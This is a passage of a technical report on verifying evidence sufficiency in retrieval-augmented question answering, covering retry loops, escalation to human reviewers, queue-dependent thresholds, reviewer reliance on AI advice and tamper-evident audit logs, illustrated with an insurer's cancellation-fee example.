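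Like Singh's score, this formula lets relevance make up for a missing answer, which is a weakness. A draft that accurately explains how to cancel but leaves out the fee might have ρ = 0.9, g = 0.8 and c = 0. Its score would be 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, well above the threshold.

Before starting this loop, the facility's system runs a quicker check. A small, fast model judges whether the draft answers the question, cites its sources and is concise. If the draft fails, the system rewrites it once. The evidence for this quick check is at least as good as the evidence for the loop. On 50 test questions, adding the loop to the standard search lowered the share of unsupported claims from 9.4% to 7.9%. The share of essential facts included in the answers barely changed, from 65.5% to 66.1%, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 60.6%. On a smaller set of 19 questions, removing the quick check raised unsupported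 claims from 7.7% to 11.4%, while removing the loop lowered them slightly, to 7.1%. None of these differences is statistically reliable. Most of the benefit from extra rounds came in the first one. The loop is also slow. Total time in a ten-query test of the system's reasoning mode ranged from 40 to 178 seconds, depending on the model that planned the searches.

### Checking each required fact

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) prevents relevance from making up for a missing fact. A language model first lists the claims that the evidence must support. For the insurer, one claim could be that a cancellation fee does or does not apply, and another that the fee is a certain amount. After each search, a 3-billion-parameter model compares every new sentence with every claim and labels the pair as a match, a partial match or no match. The search stops only when every claim has a match. The passages on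 how to cancel would match neither claim, so the search would continue.

Roh and Han tested HALT on search agents limited to eight rounds per question, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The 3-billion-parameter agent tended to search for too long, and HALT cut some of the extra rounds. The 7-billion-parameter agent tended to stop too early, and HALT identified the questions on which it should continue.

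| Dataset | Rounds saved, claims written by a model | Rounds saved, claims from the dataset's own annotations | Larger agent stopped before full coverage | Accuracy gained by continuing, model-written claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 18% | 45% | 51% | 7.1 points |
| 2Wiki | 17% | 37% | 64% | 2.8 points |
| MuSiQue | 2% | 20% | 79% | 3.6 points |

The savings with model-written claims are the realistic ones, because a live system has no annotations, and they came with little or no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, they cut the average time per question from 47.4 to 40.6 seconds, although the total text processed went up. The gains from continuing matter more for a retry loop. Among the HotpotQA questions that the larger agent had stopped working on too early, continuing until every claim had a match, or until the budget ran out, raised accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%. Using the full budget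 on all of them gave 31.1%, so the extra rounds after full coverage did not help.

These tests used small collections that always contained the answer. When Roh and Han switched to all of Wikipedia, the share of HotpotQA questions with every claim matched fell from 67.6% to 6.4%. Accuracy was higher on those questions (39.1%, compared with 10.9% overall), but most of the answers were still wrong.

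Like RINSE, HALT would miss the insurer's conflict, because either the £40 or the £60 passage could match both claims and end the search. A system that uses HALT still needs a separate check for contradictions.

### Whether more searching improves answers

An agent can find the missing evidence and still answer incorrectly. In the test by Wei and colleagues, the checklist removed 148 cases of missing evidence, but wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. (The accuracy table implies a larger fall, to 498.) With the second retriever, they fell from 577 to 572. The share of errors in which the agent misread complete evidence or marked an item as settled too early rose from 9% to 26%, and the share in which it gave up rose from 7% to 13%. Part of the first increase is due to measurement, because only the checklist records premature decisions. Still, better searching shifted much of the problem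 to judging whether the evidence was enough, which is the evidence classifier's job. The checklist also nearly doubled the cost per question, from $0.0034 to $0.0064.

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, made two search agents answer after every search round and scored those answers. Most rounds made no difference. Improvements usually came early and then levelled off. Declines also usually came early, and later rounds rarely repaired them. A stopping rule based on predicted answer quality cut the number of rounds by about 11% and kept about 98% of the final quality.

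More searching can also make a model less likely to abstain. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the other half fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of that fall; without it, correct abstention fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. When OpenAI's o4-mini was allowed up to 19 searches, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven, while its abstention kept getting worse.

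This seems to contradict the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, in which retrieved passages made models more likely to answer "I don't know". The results probably differ because the newer test's questions are about the future, contain a false assumption or leave out a necessary detail. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state. A model can detect these problems without searching, and search results may make it less likely to detect them.

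New evidence can make a correct answer wrong. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 25,870 questions from memory and then revise each answer using five retrieved passages. Depending on the retriever, 9.3 to 13.4% of all answers changed from wrong to right, and 3.1 to 3.3% changed from right to wrong. In one case, the model correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. The top passage confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model changed its answer to her.

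Revision raised accuracy overall because only 47.4% of the first answers were right. With the meaning-based retriever, it corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 6.4% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, revising everything would lower accuracy if more than about 73% of the first answers were right. An operator with a good first search should therefore retry only the cases that the classifier holds back. A model trained to predict when revision would help still let through 38 to 46% of the harmful revisions. Choosing between the original answer and a fresh one written from the passages worked better than choosing between the original and its revision, by about two points for the main model. This favours a check before generation, since the generator can then write its first answer from the final set of passages.

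Sometimes it is better to read what the first search found than to search again. In many agent systems, a search returns only short extracts, and the agent must open a passage to read it in full. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, found that agents often answered without opening any. They added a rule that rejected an answer until the agent had read at least one passage. For GPT-5 mini on its lowest reasoning setting, this raised accuracy by 3.2 to 9.4 points on three datasets. On the medium setting, where the model already read more reliably, the rule didn't improve accuracy on one dataset and lowered it by 7 and 4 points on the others, in tests of 100 questions each. In the case of the 7-point loss, all eight answers that the rule spoiled came from runs where the forced reading used up the agent's limit of ten rounds. A retry rule can do similar damage if it triggers on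 questions that don't need it.

### How repeated checks let weak evidence through

Each retry gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly passes a fraction f of insufficient sets, and the system checks up to n sets for a question whose answer is not in the documents. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one set gets through is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The router for Qwen3-Instruct let through about 8% of the cases it should have stopped. With a first search and two retries, each such case is checked three times, and the system would answer about 22% of them (1 − 0.92³) without proper evidence.

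Real attempts are not independent. If a retry returns the same passages, the classifier will give the same verdict, and the total stays at 8%. Errors may also cluster in certain questions. For example, if the classifier is wrong 62% of the time on a difficult tenth of the insufficient cases and 2% of the time on the rest, its average error rate is still 8%, but the total falls between 8% and the figure for independent attempts.

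| Sets checked | Same verdict every time | Errors clustered in a tenth of cases | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| 5 | 8% | 19% | 34% |

Searching for a higher score can raise the total error rate above what it would be if the attempts were independent. The 8% comes from ordinary distractors, but a query rewritten to find "a cancellation charge in pounds" tends to retrieve passages that look like the answer, such as the fee for a missed payment. If the error rate rose to 15% on the first retry and 20% on the second, the total would be 37%. A rule that keeps new evidence only when its score rises, like Singh's, protects against a bad rewrite, but it also selects sets whose scores are too high by chance.

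HALT has a similar weakness, because it keeps the best match found so far for each claim and never undoes a false match. Over eight rounds with three sentences each, it compares a claim with 24 sentences. If the model wrongly matched 1% of unrelated sentences, a claim without support would still have a 21% chance of being matched. Roh and Han tested this risk by swapping in the claims from a different question, which the evidence should rarely support. Every claim still had a match in 19.6% of HotpotQA cases and 3.4% of 2Wiki cases.

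The share of false passes after a retry depends on how often the documents contain the answer. In a hypothetical case, the first check rightly holds back 100 questions, a retry finds the missing passage for 60% of those whose answer is in the documents, and the classifier passes 85% of sufficient sets and 8% of insufficient ones. If the documents contain 50 of the answers, about 31 questions pass after the retry, and 18% of those are false passes. If the documents contain only 10, about 13 pass, and 60% of those are false. With each further retry, the documents contain the answers to a smaller share of the remaining questions, because the questions that a search can fix leave the loop first.

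The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold for each retry. To keep the total error rate within 8% over three checks, the operator can set thresholds that allow 5% on the first set, 2% on the second and 1% on the third. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so this limit holds however the errors are correlated. But the error rates for retries have to be measured on passages that rewritten queries returned, since those are harder to judge. The operator can also test the whole loop at once by running every attempt on labelled questions whose answers are not in the documents, recording each question's highest score, and setting one threshold high enough to stop the desired share of the questions.

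The number of retries should be small and fixed in advance. One is a reasonable default because most of the measured gains came early. A second should be added only if evidence from the operator's own questions shows that it helps. The loop should also stop early if a new search returns only passages that have already been classified.

The system should log every attempt, with its query, passages, score and threshold. If it logged only the last attempt, a case that passed after two failures would look like a confident pass. When the budget runs out and the case goes to a human reviewer, the full log also lets the reviewer see which searches have already failed.

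## Sending doubtful cases to human reviewers

When the retries run out, or when resolving a conflict requires a fact that no document contains, the system can escalate the case to a person. Human review is by far the slowest step. If a service receives 10,000 questions a day and escalates 8% of them, at 5 minutes each, review will take about 67 hours of work a day. A cautious classifier can create far more work. The router for Qwen3-Instruct would flag 22.7% of questions if a tenth of them lacked good evidence, and reviewing all of those would take about 189 hours a day.

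Reviewers may spend less time on each case if an operator has too few of them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can request a default judgment, and court staff check the creditor's papers before a judge rules. Staff handle up to 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, although they have more than a dozen requirements to check. Research assistants who checked similar requirements for the study needed 14 minutes per request. Of 188 requests the court had granted, the researchers found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment and 10% asked for too much money.

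### How a backlog changes the threshold

If the 800 cases arrive at random over an eight-hour day and all reviewers share one queue, the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the average wait before a review starts. The table also shows the effect of escalating 9% of questions instead of 8%. The calculation uses review times that vary randomly around five minutes and leaves out breaks, so a real team would need more people.

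| Reviewers | Cases they can handle per day | Wait at 8% escalated (800 cases) | Wait at 9% escalated (900 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 768 | Backlog grows by 32 a day | Backlog grows by 132 a day |
| 9 | 864 | 5.7 minutes | Backlog grows by 36 a day |
| 10 | 960 | 1.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| 11 | 1,056 | 0.6 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

With eight reviewers, the backlog reaches 640 cases after 20 working days, and a new case then waits almost seven working hours. Nine reviewers can barely keep up. If the operator makes the classifier slightly stricter and the escalation rate rises by one percentage point, their backlog starts growing without limit.

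The threshold for escalation should therefore depend on the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out how. In their model, a language model's answer arrives with a confidence level, and the system either releases it or sends it to experts, who are always right. Wrong answers, reviews and waiting all have a cost. At any given time, the system should escalate if the probability that the answer is right is below

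τ(b) = 1 − M(b) / F

Here b is the number of cases already waiting and F is the cost of a wrong answer. M(b) is the full cost of adding one more case to the queue, including the reviewer's time and the extra waiting it causes. This threshold is the same as the earlier one, 1 − R/F, except that M(b), which rises with the backlog, replaces the fixed cost of a review, R.

Saketos and colleagues simulated experts of different speeds. When the expert cleared every case at once, the average threshold was 0.875 and 99% of questions got a right answer. When the expert had only a 20% chance of finishing a case in each round, the average threshold fell to 0.27 and the share of right answers to 77%. The language model alone answered 68% correctly. Even with the slow expert, fewer than one case was waiting on average, because the system released more doubtful answers to keep the queue short.

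Rules that ignored the backlog did worse. In a test on medical exam questions with a slow expert, two such rules kept the queue full in 41 to 56% of rounds. A full queue can't take another case, so the system had to release the next answer no matter how doubtful it was.

The system in this model can only release or escalate, so it has to lower its standards when it is busy. If it could also abstain, it wouldn't have to lower them much. The next table uses the insurer's costs of £30 for a false pass and £5 for a false hold.

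| Full cost of one more review | Answer if p is above | Abstain if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| £3.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| £3.50 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| £4.00 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| £4.29 or more | 0.86 | 0.86 |

As the backlog grows, the range in which escalation makes sense shrinks from both ends and then disappears. The system never answers below 0.86. On a busy day, more customers are told that the documents don't settle their question, but few more get a wrong fee.

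Reviewers also differ in skill, and the best ones have limited time. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that the best rule gives each case to the person with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a penalty for using that person's time (a "shadow price"). Suppose a specialist correctly resolves 95% of conflicts and 92% of missing-evidence cases, and a generalist 90% and 91%. If the penalty is 3 points for the specialist and zero for the generalist, conflicts go to the specialist (92 against 90) and missing-evidence cases go to the generalist (91 against 89). The system can estimate each person's penalty as it runs by keeping a count that rises when they receive more than their share of cases.

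### Which cases to review first

The obvious order is to start with the cases most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste time on errors that a reviewer can't easily fix. They rank cases by

review value = (r × c × h) / q

where r is the risk that the answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer can repair it (from 0 to 1), h is the harm it would do, and q is the cost of the review.

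They tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, after deliberately making half of the answers wrong. The limit for review was 20% of the answers, or 144.

| Share of the 360 wrong answers | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unreviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Left wrong after review and repair | 0.881 | 0.716 | 0.600 |

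The first row barely changes because 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers leave at least 60% unreviewed, and both rankings already used almost every review on a wrong answer. But about 43 of the wrong answers reviewed were repairable when ranked by risk, compared with about 102 when ranked by review value.

No human repaired anything in this test. Park and colleagues assumed that reviewers could always repair a wrong number, since the right one is in the source, but could never repair a claim stretched beyond its evidence. They also gave every review the same cost. Their estimates of c rest on the same error types as the scoring, so part of the gain comes from that overlap. When they raised both components of c by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (0.888 against 0.881). The ranking also left more of the serious errors in place, because those were harder to repair. The harm-weighted share of wrong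 answers left unreviewed rose from 0.549 to 0.668.

The formula needs a change before it can rank cases that the system holds before generation. Park and colleagues studied finished answers, which reach the user unless someone reviews them. A held case does not reach anyone, so leaving it unreviewed costs a delay or a lost answer, not a wrong one. Without a reviewer, the insurer would take the cheaper of answering and abstaining:

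| Probability that the evidence is sufficient | Cheaper action without a reviewer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Answer | £1.50 |
| 0.86 | Either | about £4.29 |
| 0.60 | Abstain | £3.00 |
| 0.20 | Abstain | £1.00 |

A review can prevent at most the expected loss from the automatic decision to release or hold an answer. This loss is highest near the threshold, so reviews are most valuable there. A ranking by risk would put the cases with the weakest evidence first, but they are among those that benefit least from review.

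Whether a reviewer can resolve a case still matters, because reviewers can sometimes supply what the documents lack. If the passages give fees of £40 and £60, a reviewer with access to the customer's contract can settle the question in a minute. A question on a subject that no document covers might take ten minutes and still go unanswered, so the system should abstain on such questions at once. Low-ranked cases could also stay in the queue forever, so the system needs a maximum wait, after which it tells the customer that it has no answer.

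### What the reviewer should see

For the customer whose policy has two versions, the reviewer's screen could show:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question, as the customer typed it | "Is there a fee for cancelling my policy, and how much is it?" |
| Passages, with source and date | 2024 policy: £40. 2026 policy: £60 |
| Missing or conflicting point | Which version covers this customer |
| Retries | One search for contract dates, which found nothing |
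| Classifier's verdict | Conflicting, with a probability of 0.91 |

The best evidence for a layout like this comes from the court study. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", quotes the lines it relied on, and highlights them in the original document. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%. It helped most when the reviewer had to find one fact in many pages. For example, errors in checking the balance owed fell by 62%, while errors in comparing the amounts in two documents fell by only 5%.

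The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some where students working without it were right. An operator might reduce these errors by asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this order made people rely less on wrong advice. Explanations are less dependable. They reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which they made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

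The description of the gap reveals the verdict, so it also has to appear later. The first screen could show only the question and the passages, and ask "Which passage settles this?" The second could add the conflicting point, the retries and the verdict. The reviewer would still know that the system had classified the case as doubtful, because only doubtful cases enter the queue.

The wording of this first step probably matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts meant to make people think before accepting AI-written drafts. People accepted the fewest faulty drafts when given a prompt about assumptions and the most when given a "what if" prompt. The step also takes time. An extra 30 seconds on each of 800 daily cases adds almost seven hours of work, so an operator might use it only where a wrong answer would do serious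 harm.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, measured how well human review removes fabrications. In 60 runs, a language model rewrote ten invented résumés to suit different job advertisements. A reviewer then corrected each result against a list of what the original résumé did and did not contain. Before review, 58 of the 60 runs contained at least one fabrication. After review, 44 of those 58 still did, and one previously clean run had gained an error.

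| Kind of fabrication | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names or contact details | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Items listed as absent from the résumé | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Exaggerated or altered claims | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Limiting words dropped, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| Other new claims without support | 244 | 111 | 55% |

The review worked better than the count of runs suggests, since the average number of fabrications per résumé fell from 6.9 to 2.8. But the reviewer missed dropped limiting words almost half the time, even with the list at hand. This is a concern for evidence review, because dropping a limiting word is the same error as turning "a fee may apply" into "a fee applies". In separate runs without a reviewer, strict factual rules in the prompt cut the average from 6.8 to 0.9. The only reviewer was Takano, who confirmed one of the 60 résumés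 without editing it. Reviewers may do better on an escalated question with five passages, which is a smaller task than a whole résumé.

Reviewers can do worse with advice than without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the exact figures may not apply to a real tool. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, who did worse with wrong advice than with none.

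People may be especially likely to miss what the AI misses. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants judged medical images with AI help and wrongly followed the AI in 7.8% of trials. In every one of these errors, the participant missed a real abnormality that the AI had also missed. Some participants made far more of these errors than others. The rate on the same images would have been 11.4% under the dataset's original labels, which contained mistakes, so a test of reviewers needs correct labels to measure their error rate accurately.

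Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing escalation itself in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave people recruited online the questions on which GPT-5 mini was least confident. The people alone got 28.4% right and the model alone got 37.7%, so handing over the doubtful questions would have lowered accuracy. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their score to 38.3%. About two-thirds of that gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where their score rose by 17.4 points. On the questions the model got wrong, their score rose by 5.3 points, but this increase was not statistically reliable.

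These people were not experts, and the questions included some of the hardest in any public test. Still, the result suggests that a doubtful case should go to a reviewer only if the reviewer can do something the system can't. For example, an insurance clerk has such an advantage if they can open the customer's contract, but perhaps not if they see only the same five passages as the system.

The classifier has already flagged every case in an escalation queue, so a reviewer who trusts it too much will confirm the hold, which loses good answers but lets no bad ones out. Trusting it too little is more dangerous. When the router flags 22.7% of questions, about 59% of its alarms are false, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to disregard a warning system. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in most cases may start releasing them without looking.

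Operators can measure both habits by mixing cases with known answers into the queue, some with sound evidence and some without. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends scoring people on both catching errors and leaving correct output alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. The reviewer should also mark the passage that settled the question. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of only "accept" or "reject" doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the case carefully.

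The cost of a review should include the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes, based on measured error rates. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the evidence is sufficient, and that releasing a bad answer costs the insurer £30 and withholding a good one £5. Answering then costs £6 on average, abstaining £4 and a review without mistakes £3. If the reviewer releases one in five bad cases and wrongly holds one in twenty good ones, the average cost of a review rises to £3 + (0.2 × 0.2 × £30) + (0.8 × 0.05 × £5) = £4.40, so abstaining is the better choice.

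### Handovers in customer service

Customer-service systems hand over far more than 8% of their cases to humans. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared LinkedIn's old and new support assistants in a two-week randomised test on live traffic.

| Measure | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Product and technical questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% |
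| Cancellations completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Cases sent to the correct human team | 38.2% | 68.8% |

Even with the new assistant, people handled 57% of the conversations about product or technical questions. At that rate, 10,000 conversations a day would need about 480 hours of human work if each one a person handled took five minutes. Conversations that ended without a person didn't necessarily end with a correct answer, although customer satisfaction did not fall during the test. The last row, which comes from 356 labelled decisions in each group, may matter most to a customer in the queue, because a case that reaches the wrong team has to wait again. The new assistant still misdirected almost a third of cases.

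In some cases, the system should ask the customer a question instead of sending the case to a reviewer. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which a language model reads the retrieved evidence and chooses whether to answer, ask for clarification or hand the case to a person. Asking when the policy started could settle the choice between £40 and £60 without a reviewer. Ordinary code, not the model, enforces the rules for handing over and limits how often the system may ask, so a customer can't get stuck in a loop of questions. After launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of a sample of the new system's sessions correct, compared with 79.00% for the older RAG system. The evaluation did not separately test whether the system handed over the right cases.

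Airbnb has tried an AI assistant for support work in which a human specialist handles every case. Bako, Min and colleagues (2026) tested it on 132 past cases in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*. The assistant writes step-by-step guidance and attaches quotations from company policy, and a program rejects any quotation that doesn't match its source word for word. It takes about 90 seconds per case, compared with 8 to 9 seconds for the company's existing assistant. A language model rated the guidance equivalent to what specialists had approved in 99.2% of cases, but rated the quotations sufficient to support that guidance in only 83.3%. In the remaining cases, about one in six, a specialist would have to open the full articles to check guidance that was usually right.

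## What the audit log records and how it is kept

The audit log has to contain enough to reconstruct which passages the system retrieved, how the classifier scored them, which routing rule applied, what the reviewer decided and which answer went out. Suppose a reviewer settles the customer's question and the system replies that cancelling costs £40, but three months later the insurer charges £60. An employee investigating the complaint needs the log because the documents, models and thresholds may have changed since the reply.

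*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar, invented case at a bank. A customer follows a chatbot's advice on a mortgage, and the bank later judges the mortgage unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which prompt and settings it used, and who approved its release. In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment records and email threads. The paper therefore recommends versioning prompts, retrieval indexes and safety policies, and logging who changed them and when. Each case record can then refer to the versions in use at the time.

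### The fields of a record

Chandrasekaran proposes a basic record for EvaluatorDPT, the model trained to defer doubtful cases. The record contains an identifier for the input, the model's identifier and version, the probability of each label, the threshold, the version of the routing policy and the final label. These fields cover one decision by one model, so the record in a RAG system also has to identify the evidence, include every retry and cover what happened after classification.

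The table shows a full record, with invented values, for the customer whose documents contain two policy versions. Several fields contain a digest, a fixed-length code that a formula such as SHA-256 computes from a text. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different digest.

| Entry | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First search | Question identifier and time | Q-77120, 4 December 2026, 10:42:07 |
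| | Question text | Digest 5d0e…, with a link to a separate text store |
| | Search query | "cancellation fee amount" |
| | Passages | 2024 policy, section 7, version 3, digest 9f2c…; 2026 policy, section 7, version 1, digest 41be…; three others |
| | Probabilities | Sufficient 0.06, insufficient 0.03, conflicting 0.91 |
| | Versions | Index 88, classifier 1.4, calibration 9, routing rule 12 |
| | Thresholds applied | Answer if sufficient is above 0.90; treat as a conflict if conflicting is above 0.70 |
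| | Action | Retrieve again |
| 2. Retry | Search query | "contract start date" |
| | Passages | No new passages |
| | Probabilities | Null (classifier not run, no new passages) |
| | Action | Escalate |
| 3. Review | Reviewer and time | Reviewer 17, 10:49:30 |
| | Decision | The 2024 policy applies |
| | Evidence used | Customer's contract, page 1, digest c07a… |
| 4. Release | Versions | Generator 6.1, prompt 23 |
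| | Answer | "Cancelling before the end date costs £40." |
| | Delivery | Confirmed at 10:50:02 |

The log should record each passage's version and digest as well as its name, because someone may edit a policy page without renaming it. An investigator can use the digest to check whether the current page matches the one the classifier read. The old text can't be recovered from the digest, so the operator also has to keep every version of the page. This takes little space, because the operator stores each version only once, however many questions retrieve it.

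The reviewer's decision comes seven minutes after the first entry. The system adds it as a new entry with the same question identifier and leaves the earlier entries unchanged. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for corrections, in which a revised judgement becomes a new version that points to the one it replaces. If the investigator finds on page 6 that the customer renewed the contract in 2026, a fifth entry can correct the third. The log would then show that the classifier was right about the conflict and that the reviewer looked only at page 1.

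### Why missing values must stay missing

The classifier did not run on the retry, so the log records its probabilities as null and includes the reason. Zeros would mean that the classifier had run and ruled out all three states, which is impossible. Leaving the field out would be ambiguous, because a software fault could also have dropped it.

Zhou and colleagues apply this distinction in a format for checking whether AI search answers omit a source's commercial ties. Each of four judgements can be yes, no or unresolved, and their software does not accept a zero or a missing field in place of a null. If any judgement is unresolved, so is the result. This strict rule settles only 16 of the 81 possible combinations, while a looser rule that stopped as soon as one judgement decided the outcome would settle 66. An audit log can avoid choosing between these rules by storing the nulls and letting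 later analysts decide how strict to be.

Logging a default verdict when the classifier returns none can badly distort its measured error rate. Suppose 10,000 questions arrive and the classifier misses its deadline on 500, which the system lets through. If 30% of those lack good evidence, 150 bad cases get through without a verdict. Suppose also that 10% of the other 9,500 lack good evidence and the classifier lets through 8% of these 950, or 76. If the log listed the late cases as "sufficient", the classifier would appear to pass 226 of 1,100 bad cases, or 21%, instead of 8%.

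Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether an AI agent may take an action and logs each decision. When a store of usage counters failed, the system continued to decide some requests without the rules that depended on them. It correctly logged these rules as "not evaluated" instead of as passed.

If the system does not record a field, nobody can reliably fill it in later. For example, the final data files for EvaluatorDPT do not list the source of each training example, so Chandrasekaran cannot give an exact breakdown by source.

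### Replaying a decision

Replaying a decision means working it out again from the record. The simplest replay applies the logged routing rule to the logged probabilities and checks that the result matches the logged action. This check would be impossible if the log contained only the label and action, such as "conflicting, escalated".

The record has to include the threshold because it can change during the day with the review backlog. A case with a probability of 0.88 should go to a reviewer on a quiet morning, when the threshold is 0.90, but should get an answer in the afternoon if a backlog has lowered the threshold to 0.87. Without the threshold, an investigator can't tell whether either action was wrong.

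The record also needs to include the version of the rule's code, because two rules can turn the same probabilities and thresholds into different actions. For example, EvaluatorDPT's published rule can return a label whose probability is below its threshold, which a stricter rule would not allow.

Because the log records all three probabilities, the operator can also test a new rule on old cases. The most likely label's probability would not be enough, because the cost rule uses the probability of every possible state. The test shows which held cases a lower threshold would release, but not whether the answers would have been right, because the generator never wrote them.

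Running the classifier again is harder because it requires the old model and the exact text of the question and passages. The activation router also requires the full prompt, since changes to the prompt alter the activations. If the judge is another company's hosted model, the old version may no longer be available.

### How hash chains and signatures reveal changes

A log is weak evidence if an employee can quietly edit it after a complaint. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by giving each entry a hash, or digest, that also depends on the entry before it. Shaw's system uses this formula:

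hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i in a standard format, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, h₀. To add an entry, the system takes these steps:

1. It locks the end of the chain so that no other process can add an entry at the same time.
2. It checks that the entry is not already there.
3. It computes the entry's hash from its content and the previous hash.
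4. It inserts the entry.
5. It marks the entry as the new end of the chain and saves the change to disk.

Only then does it return its decision.

Suppose the reviewer's decision is entry 5,003, and someone later changes "2024 policy" to "2026 policy". The altered text no longer matches h₅₀₀₃. If the person replaces that hash too, entry 5,004 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the old value. To hide the edit, the person would have to recompute every later hash, which anyone who controls the whole log can do. The operator should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor, because a rewritten chain would not contain that hash.

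A digital signature adds evidence of who issued a record. The system signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes a prototype that combines signatures with hashes:

1. The system gives each decision a sequence number and adds it to the log.
2. It returns a signed receipt, which includes the record's digest and sequence number and indicates whether the system has saved the record to disk.
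3. Later, it collects records into a batch and hashes them. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
4. It signs the final hash, together with the range of sequence numbers and a hash of the previous batch's statement.
5. An auditor who has a receipt can ask for the matching record and the few hashes that link it to the signed one.

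An auditor needs only 17 of these linking hashes to check one record in a batch of 100,000. Beshane's prototype took 97 ms to build and sign a batch of that size and about 4 microseconds to check one record's place in it. The auditor has to obtain the public key separately from the log, because a forger could supply a false log with a matching key.

### What a valid chain cannot show

Losing the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Shaw showed this by setting the database to confirm entries before it saved them to disk, and then killing it. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the log, and every chain still passed its check. The check in the prototype from *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) even accepts an empty log.

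The outside party should therefore keep the latest sequence number as well as the latest hash. If the insurer sends both every hour and receives 10,000 questions over an eight-hour day, only entries from about the last 1,250 questions can be lost unnoticed. In Shaw's tests, up to several hundred recent entries at a time had no signed checkpoint yet.

If the system never writes an entry, the chain has no gap, so finding the omission requires comparing the log with a record kept elsewhere. Shaw compared the log with the clients' own list of requests and replies, and an insurer could compare it with its chat service's records.

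Signatures don't protect against a dishonest operator or a stolen key, because whoever holds the key can sign two different histories and show them to different people. A signature also can't prove that the classifier named in a record produced the scores.

None of these methods tests whether an entry is correct, so a reviewer's mistake about the contract would stay in the log unchanged. The software from Zhou and colleagues rejected all 192 malformed records in a test, but they note that a wrong judgement in the right format would pass every check.

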